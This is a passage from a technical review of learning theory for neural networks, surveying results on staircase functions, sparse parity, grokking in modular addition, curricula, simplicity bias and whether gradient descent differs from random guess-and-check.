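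$$f(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x)$$

They compare this to reading a text that says John is the quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. To say when John plays, the reader has to supply the missing fact that quarterbacks play football.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can express this function with $\log_2 k+1$ layers. The first layer applies one hidden permutation and one given permutation, which together make one hop. The second layer joins pairs of single hops into double hops, the third joins those into quadruple hops, and so on, so five layers are enough for $k=16$ hops.

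Learning the function from full-length examples is much harder. Wang and colleagues proved that an SQ learner must either make at least $N^{ck}$ queries, for some constant $c$, or have averages accurate to about $N^{-ck}$. About $kN\log N$ examples contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations, but the task is still hard because a partly correct answer is almost uncorrelated with the full one. A learner with 15 of the 16 hidden permutations right and the last one badly wrong predicts little better than chance, much as in sparse parity.

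With easier examples, the amount of training needed becomes polynomial in $k$ and $N$. In one version, the transformer first gets one-hop examples, then two-hop, then four-hop and so on. On the order of $k^4N^6$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling $k$ multiplies this number by 16, while it squares $N^{ck}$.

In the other version, training mixes examples of all lengths from the start, and the polynomial guarantee still holds. Until a layer has learned its hops, it spreads its attention evenly over the input and passes on nothing informative, so the layer above gets essentially no gradient. Once the first layer has learned single hops, the second begins to get a gradient. The layers therefore learn from the bottom up even though the examples aren't ordered by length. This is closer to incremental construction, as defined earlier, than anything in the layer-by-layer proofs,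 because the early parts lower the error on the short examples and stay in the network, where the later parts use them.

The guarantee relies on simplifying assumptions that the weights that copy information between positions are fixed in advance in the right pattern, each hop length has its own output, and each stage of training consists of one or two large gradient steps. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a standard transformer on four-hop compositions. It failed when all its training examples had four hops, but succeeded when trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-hop examples.

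*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) makes the curriculum part of the algorithm, so the resources required grow even more slowly, at a rate below any power of the sequence length. However, the procedure builds on a basic learner such as next-token prediction and selects its next request, so the result doesn't describe ordinary gradient descent.

### Reusing the data

The leap formula assumes that training uses each example only once. Abbe and colleagues expected that repeated passes would reduce the number of examples needed to about $n^{\text{Leap}/2}$ and no further. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) disproved this. For many targets with a large leap, the network can find the relevant directions in two gradient steps on the same batch, which needs only a fixed multiple of $n$ examples.

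One test case is the label $y=z^3-3z$, where $z$ is an unknown weighted sum of the inputs and follows a standard bell curve. A one-pass learner at first relies on the average of $y\,z$ to identify the weighted sum, but that average is $3-3=0$, so it doesn't help. The average of $y^3z$ is 324, so a learner that could cube the labels would identify the sum easily. Using the same examples twice has an effect similar to cubing the labels. The first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on each example's label. When the network sees the same example again, its output already depends on that label, and multiplying by the label again produces powers of $y$.

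*Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) makes the same distinction for query learners. Restricted learners can only average the label times a function of the input, while full SQ learners can transform the label first, which can let them learn from far fewer examples. The leap matches the limits of the restricted learners.

Reusing data doesn't help with sparse parity, because the label is always +1 or −1. Its square is 1 and its cube is the label again, so no transformation yields anything new. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) found the same division in a broader analysis. When a two-layer network takes two gradient steps on each example, it finds almost all relevant directions within about $n\log n$ steps, but sparse parities are among the exceptions. The network can still learn some of the hard directions one after another if the target links them to easier ones.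 Reusing data thus removes many of the stages that one-pass training has to go through, so a target's leap is not a fixed measure of how hard it is for gradient descent to learn.

### Networks built to imitate other algorithms

These limits don't apply to every network. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The network has to start from carefully designed weights, though the design doesn't depend on the target. Its circuits carry out the steps of the other algorithm, and the gradient updates record the results. Such a network could run Gaussian elimination and learn a long parity without any intermediate terms.

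The proof uses one example per step. Abbe and Sandon showed that when gradients are averaged over very large batches and contain a moderate amount of noise, no starting weights allow a network to learn products of $k$ bits efficiently unless $k$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues located the boundary between these two cases in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021). A specially built network can imitate any learner when the rounding error in the gradient is less than $1/(8b)$, where $b$ is the batch size. For batches of 1,000 examples, that requires about 13 bits of precision, and standard 32-bit arithmetic has 24.

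So practical training is usually precise enough for gradient descent to escape the SQ limits, given the right network. If ordinary training doesn't escape them, the reason must be that ordinary networks start from random weights and aren't built to read the fine digits of the gradient. An SQ lower bound like the one for composed permutations is good evidence about such networks, but it doesn't prove that every form of stochastic gradient descent has the same limit. This is why the staircase proofs specify "regular" networks, in which the connections between two layers all follow the same random rule and the starting weights come from one symmetric distribution.

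Whether a target offers usable steps can also depend on the learner. Suppose a staircase lacks its lower half, so that the shortest product has 15 bits and the longest has all 30. An SQ learner can start at the top, where the product contains every bit, and find the next product down by testing which bit to drop. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that regular networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn such targets efficiently as $n$ grows, because the networks would have to start at the bottom, where the first step introduces 15 variables at once.

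### Whether natural data supplies the steps

All these theorems assume specific kinds of data. They prove that gradient descent can build a program in stages if the target or the examples provide the right kind of stages, but they don't prove that images, text or computer code provide such stages.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that physical processes often have a hierarchical structure, with local interactions between one scale and the next, which could give natural tasks the same structure. But it also notes that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of small pieces. This includes the pseudorandom functions that gradient descent cannot learn in practice, so being composed of small pieces can't be what makes natural tasks learnable. Learnability depends on whether the pieces leave a detectable trace in the data.

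Daniely argues that the steps come from human teaching, since people label wheels and windows as well as cars, and the internet contains an enormous number of descriptions at every level of difficulty. This is plausible for language models, which train on such text. But the theorem assumes that every example comes with all its labels, and Daniely acknowledges that in practice an example usually has just one.

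The input distribution can also provide intermediate steps that the target lacks. Uniform random bits are close to the worst case for parity. If each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a covariance of about 0.19 with each of its own bits and zero with every other bit, so the gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant bits from the start. Natural inputs are not uniform random bits, so the strongest negative results are a poor guide to training on real data.

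In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) directly compared artificial and natural data. They made a classification task in which the two classes differed in their averages, in the correlations between pairs of inputs, and in more complex patterns. A two-layer network learned these differences in that order, with long plateaus, and took over a million steps to learn the complex patterns. When they linked the hidden variables behind the pairwise and complex patterns, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the complex patterns after about ten thousand steps. They proved that, for a single unit, this link reduces the number of examples needed from about $n^3$ to about $n\log^2 n$.

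The same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, also improved without plateaus. The linked version is therefore the better model of these images, which suggests that their simple patterns help networks find the complex ones. But this evidence is mainly the shape of the error curves for one collection of photographs, and it doesn't show any part of a program that the network built early and used later.

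## Small networks watched while they find a known solution

The proofs apply to networks and data simple enough to analyse. In experiments, researchers can train more ordinary networks on a task whose solution they know, save the weights during training, and check how much of the solution is present at each point.

### Sparse parity as a test of random search

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on sparse parity: two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 units, transformers, and a single unit whose output rises and falls like a sine wave. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered, and each training step used fresh examples. With a suitable batch size and learning rate, every kind of network solved these problems within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. In a typical run, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly to zero.

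A random search would produce the same kind of curve, because it makes no visible progress until it finds the answer. But four details of the runs don't fit a random search.

The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, and the power rose with $k$, the number of bits that mattered. We would expect the time for a random search over weight settings to grow exponentially with $n$ even for small $k$, because random weights are almost never near a correct solution. A random search over sets of $k$ bits would give the observed kind of growth, but nothing in the starting weights of these networks favoured functions of only a few bits.

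Barak and colleagues did a million training runs and saw no successes near the start. A memoryless search would have produced some, because it is more likely to finish on its first try than on any later one. It finishes within a hundredth of its median time in about 0.7 per cent of runs, which would be about 7,000 of the million.

A run's finishing time depended more on its starting weights than on its training examples. Runs with the same starting weights but different random examples finished at similar times, while runs with different starting weights finished at very different times.

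The growth also followed a higher power of $n$ for larger $n$, whereas a random search over sets of bits would follow the same power at every size. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift while the signal about the right bits is still accumulating, and that this drift distorts the signal.

A random search would also speed up in proportion to the number of units, since each unit could make its own guesses. The researchers tried networks of up to three million units on inputs of 30, 40 or 50 bits, three of which mattered. Beyond a certain width, extra units made very slow runs rarer but did not make typical runs much faster. This also counts against the idea that training mainly picks out units that happened to start out right, because a wider network contains more of them. The single-unit networks count against it too, since they had no other units to choose from.

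The networks don't seem to be doing Gaussian elimination either, since that method fails when some labels are wrong. A 100-unit network still found the right three bits out of 50 when the experimenters flipped 49 per cent of the labels at random.

### How the right bits emerge

The explanation Barak and colleagues give starts from a small difference in the gradient. Take a single unit that adds up its inputs, with every weight equal to 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. To increase agreement with the label $y$, gradient descent changes the weight on bit $i$ in proportion to the average of

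$$y\,x_i\,\mathbb 1[x_1+\cdots+x_n\ge 0]$$

where the last factor is 1 when the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is one of the $k$ relevant bits, multiplying by $x_i$ cancels it from the label and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of $k+1$ bits. The shorter product has a stronger correlation with whether most of the inputs are +1, so the relevant weights get a larger push. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, after the mathematical method of writing a function as a sum of simple waves or, here, products of bits.

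For $n=31$ and $k=4$, the average has a magnitude of about 0.0025 for each of the four relevant bits and 0.0003 for each of the 27 irrelevant ones, so the push on a relevant weight is nine times as large. But each example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the average, so a signal of 0.0025 takes on the order of 100,000 examples to stand out from the noise. Until then, the relevant weights drift slowly in one direction while the irrelevant ones mostly move at random.

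The full proof for two-layer networks requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and very large batches. For other starting weights and for sine-wave units, the researchers calculated the gap numerically on small problems and often found it comparable in size. In the sine-wave unit, the gap also grew during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

The error can stay almost flat while the weights make substantial progress. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that splits the inputs into $k$ groups, each containing one relevant bit. It takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. The push on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so growth feeds on itself. With $k=4$ and every weight starting at 1, each relevant weight $v$ follows

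$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^3$$

while the irrelevant weights stay where they are. The solution grows without limit in a finite time. Suppose each group has 100 bits:

| Share of that time elapsed | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 49.97% |
| 99% | 10 | 39% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 8% |

The relevant weights take three-quarters of the training time to double, and at that point the error has barely moved from 50 per cent. The error depends on whether each relevant weight can outweigh the combined effect of the 99 irrelevant weights in its group.

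In ordinary networks, the researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose while the error curve was flat, and the rise was clearly distinguishable from how weights wander under noise alone. They caution that a hidden measure of progress rules out only a memoryless search. A program that tests sets of bits in a fixed order also has such a measure, namely its position in the list.

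### The cost of enumeration without enumeration

The example with 31 bits has 31,465 possible sets of four. Gradient descent never tests any of them individually, yet it needs roughly 100,000 examples to detect the right bits. Training on sparse parity therefore takes about as much computation as trying every set, which is consistent with the lower bound for SQ learners.

On this task, gradient descent gathers weak evidence about every part of the program in parallel, which is neither searching through candidates nor building step by step. All the relevant weights grow during the same period, and a partly formed solution hardly lowers the error. With a large enough batch, on the order of $n^k$ examples, a single gradient step is enough to reveal all the relevant bits, so the parts are not found in sequence.

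Training need not complete a program's lower layers first, even when the program divides naturally into layers. Barak and colleagues built networks whose units square their inputs, so one layer can multiply at most two bits. A three-layer network can compute the product of four bits by multiplying the bits in pairs and then multiplying the two results. But training the first layer by itself fails. No function that a single squaring layer can compute correlates with a four-bit product, so the average gradient is exactly zero.

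When all the layers were trained together, three-layer networks learned products of up to four bits out of 30 within 20,000 steps in all ten runs, and slightly wider four-layer networks learned products of up to six bits within 50,000 steps. The gradient for a first-layer weight passes through the layers above, which multiply in further bits even when their weights are random, and this can make the correlation nonzero. The lower parts of the program become learnable only because the upper layers already exist in rough form. This reverses the order in the layer-by-layer proofs, where each finished layer makes the next one learnable.

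### Addition on a circle

Modular addition has more internal structure to watch than sparse parity, which has almost none. It is addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 plus 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the test pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

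The trained network does its addition with angles. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and its counterpart for sines. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct.

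One frequency would not separate the answers well. With $k=1$, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. The network therefore relies on the algorithm, and the remaining structure in its outputs slightly interferes with that algorithm.

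Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. The first, restricted loss, uses only the parts of the outputs that belong to the five frequencies. If it falls, the circuit is getting better at the task. The second, excluded loss, removes those frequencies and is calculated on the training pairs. If it rises, the network is relying more on the circuit and less on memorized answers.

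| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit grows for about 8,000 epochs before the network's answers to new pairs improve. They improve suddenly when training removes the memorized answers that had outweighed the circuit's output.

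The training loss is already close to zero while the circuit forms, so reducing errors on the examples can't be the main cause. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay. The sum of squared weights falls throughout this phase, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. Partial versions of the circuit seem to help because the network can then fit the same examples with smaller weights. If we count weight decay as part of the loss, this looks like gradient descent making steady progress towards a program.

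It is weaker evidence that the program's parts came one after another. Both measures track the five frequencies together, and they don't show whether the network learned to place numbers on the circle before it learned to combine the angles. They also wouldn't detect any part that the network later lost.

### Grokking as a competition

Memorizing and generalizing look like two rival programs in these results. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the generalizing circuit does not, so the two should be equally efficient at some critical amount of data.

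Near that point, the theory predicts that a network may settle at partial test accuracy. Below it, a network should switch to memorizing even if it has already learned to generalize. Varma and colleagues observed both effects and called the second one "ungrokking", in which test accuracy falls from perfect back to low. This matters for the argument about construction because it means training can dismantle a finished program. At least here, the relative efficiency of the two solutions can matter more than the order in which the network learned them.

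Later work complicates the competition account. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. They measured how long each size took to generalize and, separately, how long it took to memorize an equivalent amount of random data. Memorization slowed sharply as the data filled more of the network's estimated capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs of memorization when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when it would fill half.

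As a result, smaller networks often generalized with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the examples. Grokking appeared in larger networks, at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. The formulas also predicted that no network size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168, and the results for moduli 197 and 199 agreed with this prediction. These networks can evidently learn the general algorithm without first memorizing the whole training set.

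In other networks, the early solution does seem to contribute to the final one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network with 512 units and a modulus of 23. While it was memorizing, waves of many frequencies were already growing in each unit, and together they fitted the training pairs but not new ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker waves from each unit while the strongest kept growing. On this account, the memorizing solution is a noisy version of the general one, and training cleans it up. (Which wave wins in each unit depends on the starting weights.)

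That differs from the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, which did not use its five final frequencies during memorization. The two networks have different designs, so both descriptions may be right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can change the circuit a network learns, and that one-layer transformers learn substantially fewer frequencies than one-layer fully connected networks. What is observed while one small network trains may therefore not hold for another, even on the same task.

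The jump in test accuracy is not reliable evidence of a new circuit either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared transformers before and after grokking on tasks that require combining facts, and found that both followed the same internal reasoning paths. Grokking had brought memorized facts into a circuit that already existed. In other cases, test accuracy jumped late without such a circuit forming.

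Generalization sometimes comes late, and *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) distinguishes two explanations for the delay. The generalizing solutions might be rare, or they might be common but hard to reach from the memorizing ones. The paper cites earlier measurements in which the number of available weight settings did not fall sharply as networks moved from memorizing to generalizing. These measurements suggest that rarity is not the main obstacle, but they don't show what route the weights take.

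### Adding and withholding simpler tasks

Modular addition is a single task, so an experimenter can't easily remove a step to see what happens. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, designed a task that allows this. The input has 64 random bits plus four control bits, which indicate what the network should compute. Each control bit stands for the parity of its own set of four random bits, and the sets don't overlap. When all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all those 16 bits.

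The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small parities and the large one, and 27 learned the large parity within two billion examples, most of those within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the large parity alone, and none learned it in as many examples. Only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were of the large parity, so the networks that learned it had seen far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

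We would expect this if the networks reused the small parities. There are $4.9\times10^{14}$ ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four small parities in one layer only has to combine their results in the next. The extra tasks would not help a search that enumerates complete programs.

Depth also helped. Networks with a second hidden layer learned the large parity in 27 of 40 runs, while those with one hidden layer learned it in 19 and took longer. But networks with one hidden layer still did better when trained on the mixture than on the large parity alone, even though they have no later layer in which to combine finished parities. Michaud and colleagues conclude that some of the mixture's benefit doesn't come from composing early features in later layers. One possibility is that the network learns from the small tasks which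 16 bits matter.

The experiment withheld the small tasks but did not block the circuits for them, so it doesn't directly show that the network used those circuits to compute the large parity. The researchers found dense connections with no obvious structure in similar networks. Removing units to delete one composite task while keeping another often left part of the unwanted task recoverable. They also call the task fairly contrived and note that people in many fields successfully train specialised networks on narrow data.

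Another way to supply intermediate steps is to have the network write them out. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a curriculum in which a network first learns to produce a series of intermediate bits, the last of which is the parity. Training then shortens the series in stages, with the aim of getting the network to give the answer directly. The network starts with a fixed unit that outputs 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones, which makes it unusually well suited to parity.

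In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) gave a network intermediate targets on a less artificial task, turning digits into English number names. They wrote a short program for the task and trained a separate model to follow its structure. They then trained a ten-layer transformer to match that model's intermediate results, one level per layer, as well as to produce the right words. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent overall, and from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent for numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. But the original training set had only 300 numbers and little evidence about how to handle such zeros, so the intermediate targets may have helped by supplying missing information about the rule rather than by making an existing solution easier to reach.

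Their parity experiments bear more directly on the order of learning. In one, a network was trained on 32 tasks, each of which combined its own private parity with a parity shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 only when both parities were 1. A network that has learned only the private parity can answer with certainty when that parity is 0, but does no better than chance when it is 1, which leaves an average uncertainty of exactly half a bit. In the run they show, the loss on one task fell to that level, stayed there, and then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity. Learning the private parity thus lowered the error before the network had learned the whole program, which learning part of a single parity cannot do.

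In another experiment, some tasks (the "children") used the answer to a simpler "parent" task. Minniti and colleagues changed only how often each kind appeared in training. When children appeared 1.1 times as often as parents, the network learned the parents first. When children appeared five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route that didn't depend on the parents.

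These results come from three runs per setting. Learning the parent first does not prove that the child reuses it. A model of the loss in which every task is learned separately fitted the parent-first runs just as well as one in which children depend on parents. The child-first runs are more informative because they show that a network can skip a useful simpler step, even when that step is in its training data, if the harder task appears often enough.

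## Trained networks compared with networks drawn at random

The experiments described so far followed networks through training. Another approach is to test only whether trained networks resemble randomly drawn ones that fit the same examples. This approach provides the strongest case for the view that gradient descent searches through candidates, and it starts with untrained networks.

### Random weights favour simple functions

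If random weights chose evenly among the $2^{128}$ functions of seven yes/no inputs, no function would turn up twice in any sample a computer could draw. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion weight settings for their small network and found that some functions turned up again and again. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank $r$ was close to

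$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128}$$

This gives the most common function about 1.1 per cent of all draws. If the formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple. The researchers measured simplicity by writing out a function's 128 answers as a string of bits and calculating how far a standard compression method could shorten it. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

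There is a general reason why common functions have to be simple. Anyone who knows the network's design could list its functions in order of probability and pick out one with probability $P$ using about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. A function that turns up once in a thousand draws therefore has a description of about ten bits, plus a description of the design. In symbols,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate length of the function's shortest description, and $a$ and $b$ depend only on the network. The bound doesn't prove that any function is common, since a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it too. The evidence for that comes from the sampling.

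A bias towards simple functions also has to be strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. About $2^K$ functions have a description of $K$ bits. If each has probability $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has the same total probability. But if the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, the 40-bit functions together would be about a thousand times as likely as the 20-bit ones.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied this balance in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025). They used ten-layer networks of a type in which a wider spread of random weights weakens the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, so $2^{64}$ functions fit the training data. A learner that picked one of these at random, each with equal probability, would do no better than chance on the test inputs.

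With an ordinary spread of weights, complex functions were more numerous than simple ones, but each was less likely to be drawn, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled. With a spread eight times as wide, random draws still produced the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as an average function, but this did not offset the larger number of complex functions. Networks trained from such weights generalized significantly worse on simple targets, and the researchers concluded that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) could not overcome the excess of complex functions.

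This is good evidence that the bias in the parameter-function map matters. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the path training takes, because the starting weights came from the same distributions as the weights of the random networks. Widening the spread changed both which functions were common and where training began.

### How often training finds each function

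Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. One is the chance that a training run ends at $f$. The other is the chance that random weights compute $f$, given that they fit the data:

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}$$

This second quantity is called the Bayesian posterior. It is also the probability that guess and check would stop at $f$.

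In their main experiment, the researchers trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numbers. Each network trained on 10,000 images and stopped as soon as it got all of them right. The researchers identified the function each network learned by its answers on 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$ possibilities, or about $10^{30}$.

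The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the training runs and 90 per cent of the random draws. For these functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for trained networks and 1.61 per cent for random ones. The agreement also held for several other networks, datasets and versions of SGD, although settings such as the batch size caused smaller differences. The researchers concluded that the map, not any special property of SGD, is the main reason networks generalize.

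Two things weaken the result. First, the researchers used a Gaussian process in place of actual random networks. This mathematical model matches random networks exactly only when they are infinitely wide. Second, a function here is a pattern of answers on 100 images, and both methods got nearly all of them right. The researchers found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so a pattern's probability can be estimated from how hard each image is. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because the same images are hard for both trained and random networks.

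The match also broke down when the researchers randomized 20 per cent of the training labels. Trained networks then had an error rate of 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for random draws. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the random draws but 24.3 per cent of the training runs.

Mingard and colleagues explain the match and its failure by the sizes of regions in weight space. If the region that produces one function is billions of times larger than the region that produces another, training will probably end in the larger one, whatever the details of the slopes. Noisy labels shrink these differences in size, so the details of the slopes have more effect on where training ends.

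### The cost of guess and check

If a randomly drawn network computes the target function with probability $p$, the target turns up after $1/p$ draws on average. Guess and check may stop sooner, because another function may fit the examples first. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes how this makes the method behave like a choice among roughly $1/p$ hypotheses.

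Consider a wrong hypothesis that errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Among $1/p$ hypotheses, we therefore expect at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}/p$ such bad ones to fit. To keep this below 0.05, we need about

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln 20}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the numbers are:

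| Chance $p$ of drawing the target | Average draws needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-30}$ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 238 |
| $2^{-100}$ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 723 |

The number of examples needed grows slowly, while the number of draws needed grows very quickly. A method can therefore generalize well from a modest amount of data and still be impossible to run.

We can estimate the number of draws for a realistic task from an error guarantee that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated. If a single draw fits all $m$ training examples with probability $p_S$, then the average error $\varepsilon$ of the networks that fit satisfies

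$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln(1/p_S)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

except with a small probability $\delta$. For 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, they used an estimate of $p_S$ to obtain a guarantee of at most 16.9 per cent error for a network with one hidden layer. Working backwards from that figure gives $p_S\approx10^{-800}$. Guess and check would need around $10^{800}$ draws to fit images that gradient descent fits routinely.

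### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022). According to this hypothesis, networks generalize because weight settings that generalize well make up most of the volume of settings that fit the training data. They tested it on small problems with guess and check, which draws weights at random until the network fits the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained networks with a similar loss. They concluded that generalization depends mainly on the network's design and that any bias SGD has toward good solutions is secondary.

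Pakman and colleagues object that volume is not a fundamental explanation, because whether a weight setting generalizes depends on the test data as well as the training data. They regard simplicity bias as more basic. When the target is simple, a bias towards simple functions gives good solutions a large volume.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a problem with the trained networks. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such weights produce very large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the network gets all the training examples right. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training effectively stops.

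Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images, and compared them with 2,000 random networks that fitted the same images. With the original starting weights, the trained networks got 83.6 per cent of test images right and the random ones 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3 per cent. The random networks' accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer's weights in this kind of network doesn't change which digit gets the higher score.

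Part of this advantage comes from continuing to train after the network fits the examples, whereas guess and check stops at the first success. Mingard and colleagues had stopped their runs at that point in most experiments, which may help explain why they found a closer match. But Peleg and Hein also compared the networks after a single pass through the data, when the trained networks' normalized losses were similar to those of random networks. The trained networks still did better at the same loss. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted the examples, it improved nearly all of them. SGD could therefore reach better solutions from typical ones, even though the better solutions were rare.

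Widening the networks improved SGD's results and left those of guess and check about the same. Adding depth made guess and check worse, and made SGD either worse or no better. The experiments used at most 32 examples because each additional example makes guess and check need more attempts. A learner that guessed each label with equal probability would need about four billion attempts to fit 32 two-class examples.

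### Width, depth and a provable difference

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent. The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers (a matrix) from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The learner represents its answer as a product of several matrices, which act like the layers of a network.

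In one experiment, the learner got 15 measurements of a hidden five-by-five matrix. In general, 15 measurements can't determine 25 numbers. But every row of this matrix was a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers were enough to describe it. A learner that favours such matrices, called rank-one matrices, can work out all 25 numbers from the 15 measurements.

As the layers get wider, the entries of a randomly drawn product become statistically independent, so fitting the measurements gives no information about anything that wasn't measured. The paper proves that guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the matrix in a two-layer version of the problem at any width.

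Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is very likely to be close to rank one, so a draw that fits the measurements is probably close to the hidden matrix. Alexander and colleagues proved that with $d$ layers, the chance of a bad result shrinks at least as fast as $1/d$. The proof assumes that the layers only multiply matrices, that the random weights are rescaled and that the hidden matrix has exactly rank one. Since this is the kind of matrix that deep random products tend to be close to, it is not surprising that Peleg and Hein saw no such benefit from depth on images.

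The result about width doesn't directly apply to images either. A wide random network tends to give similar answers to similar images, so how it fits one image gives evidence about its answers to others. In the matrix problem, each column corresponds to the network's answer to a separate input that has nothing in common with the rest. The proof shows that gradient descent is sometimes necessary for good generalization, but not how often this is true in practice.

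### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating the volume of regions that random draws would almost never hit, and they call the logarithm of that volume entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied such a method to a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among the weight settings that fitted all the training points, those in the largest regions had very high test accuracy, especially in deeper networks.

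*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work with techniques from molecular simulation. The version published in npj Artificial Intelligence (2026) reports that networks typical of the largest volumes generally outperformed those SGD found, especially when the networks were narrow. On this evidence, SGD is if anything slightly worse than a random draw among networks that fit the data well.

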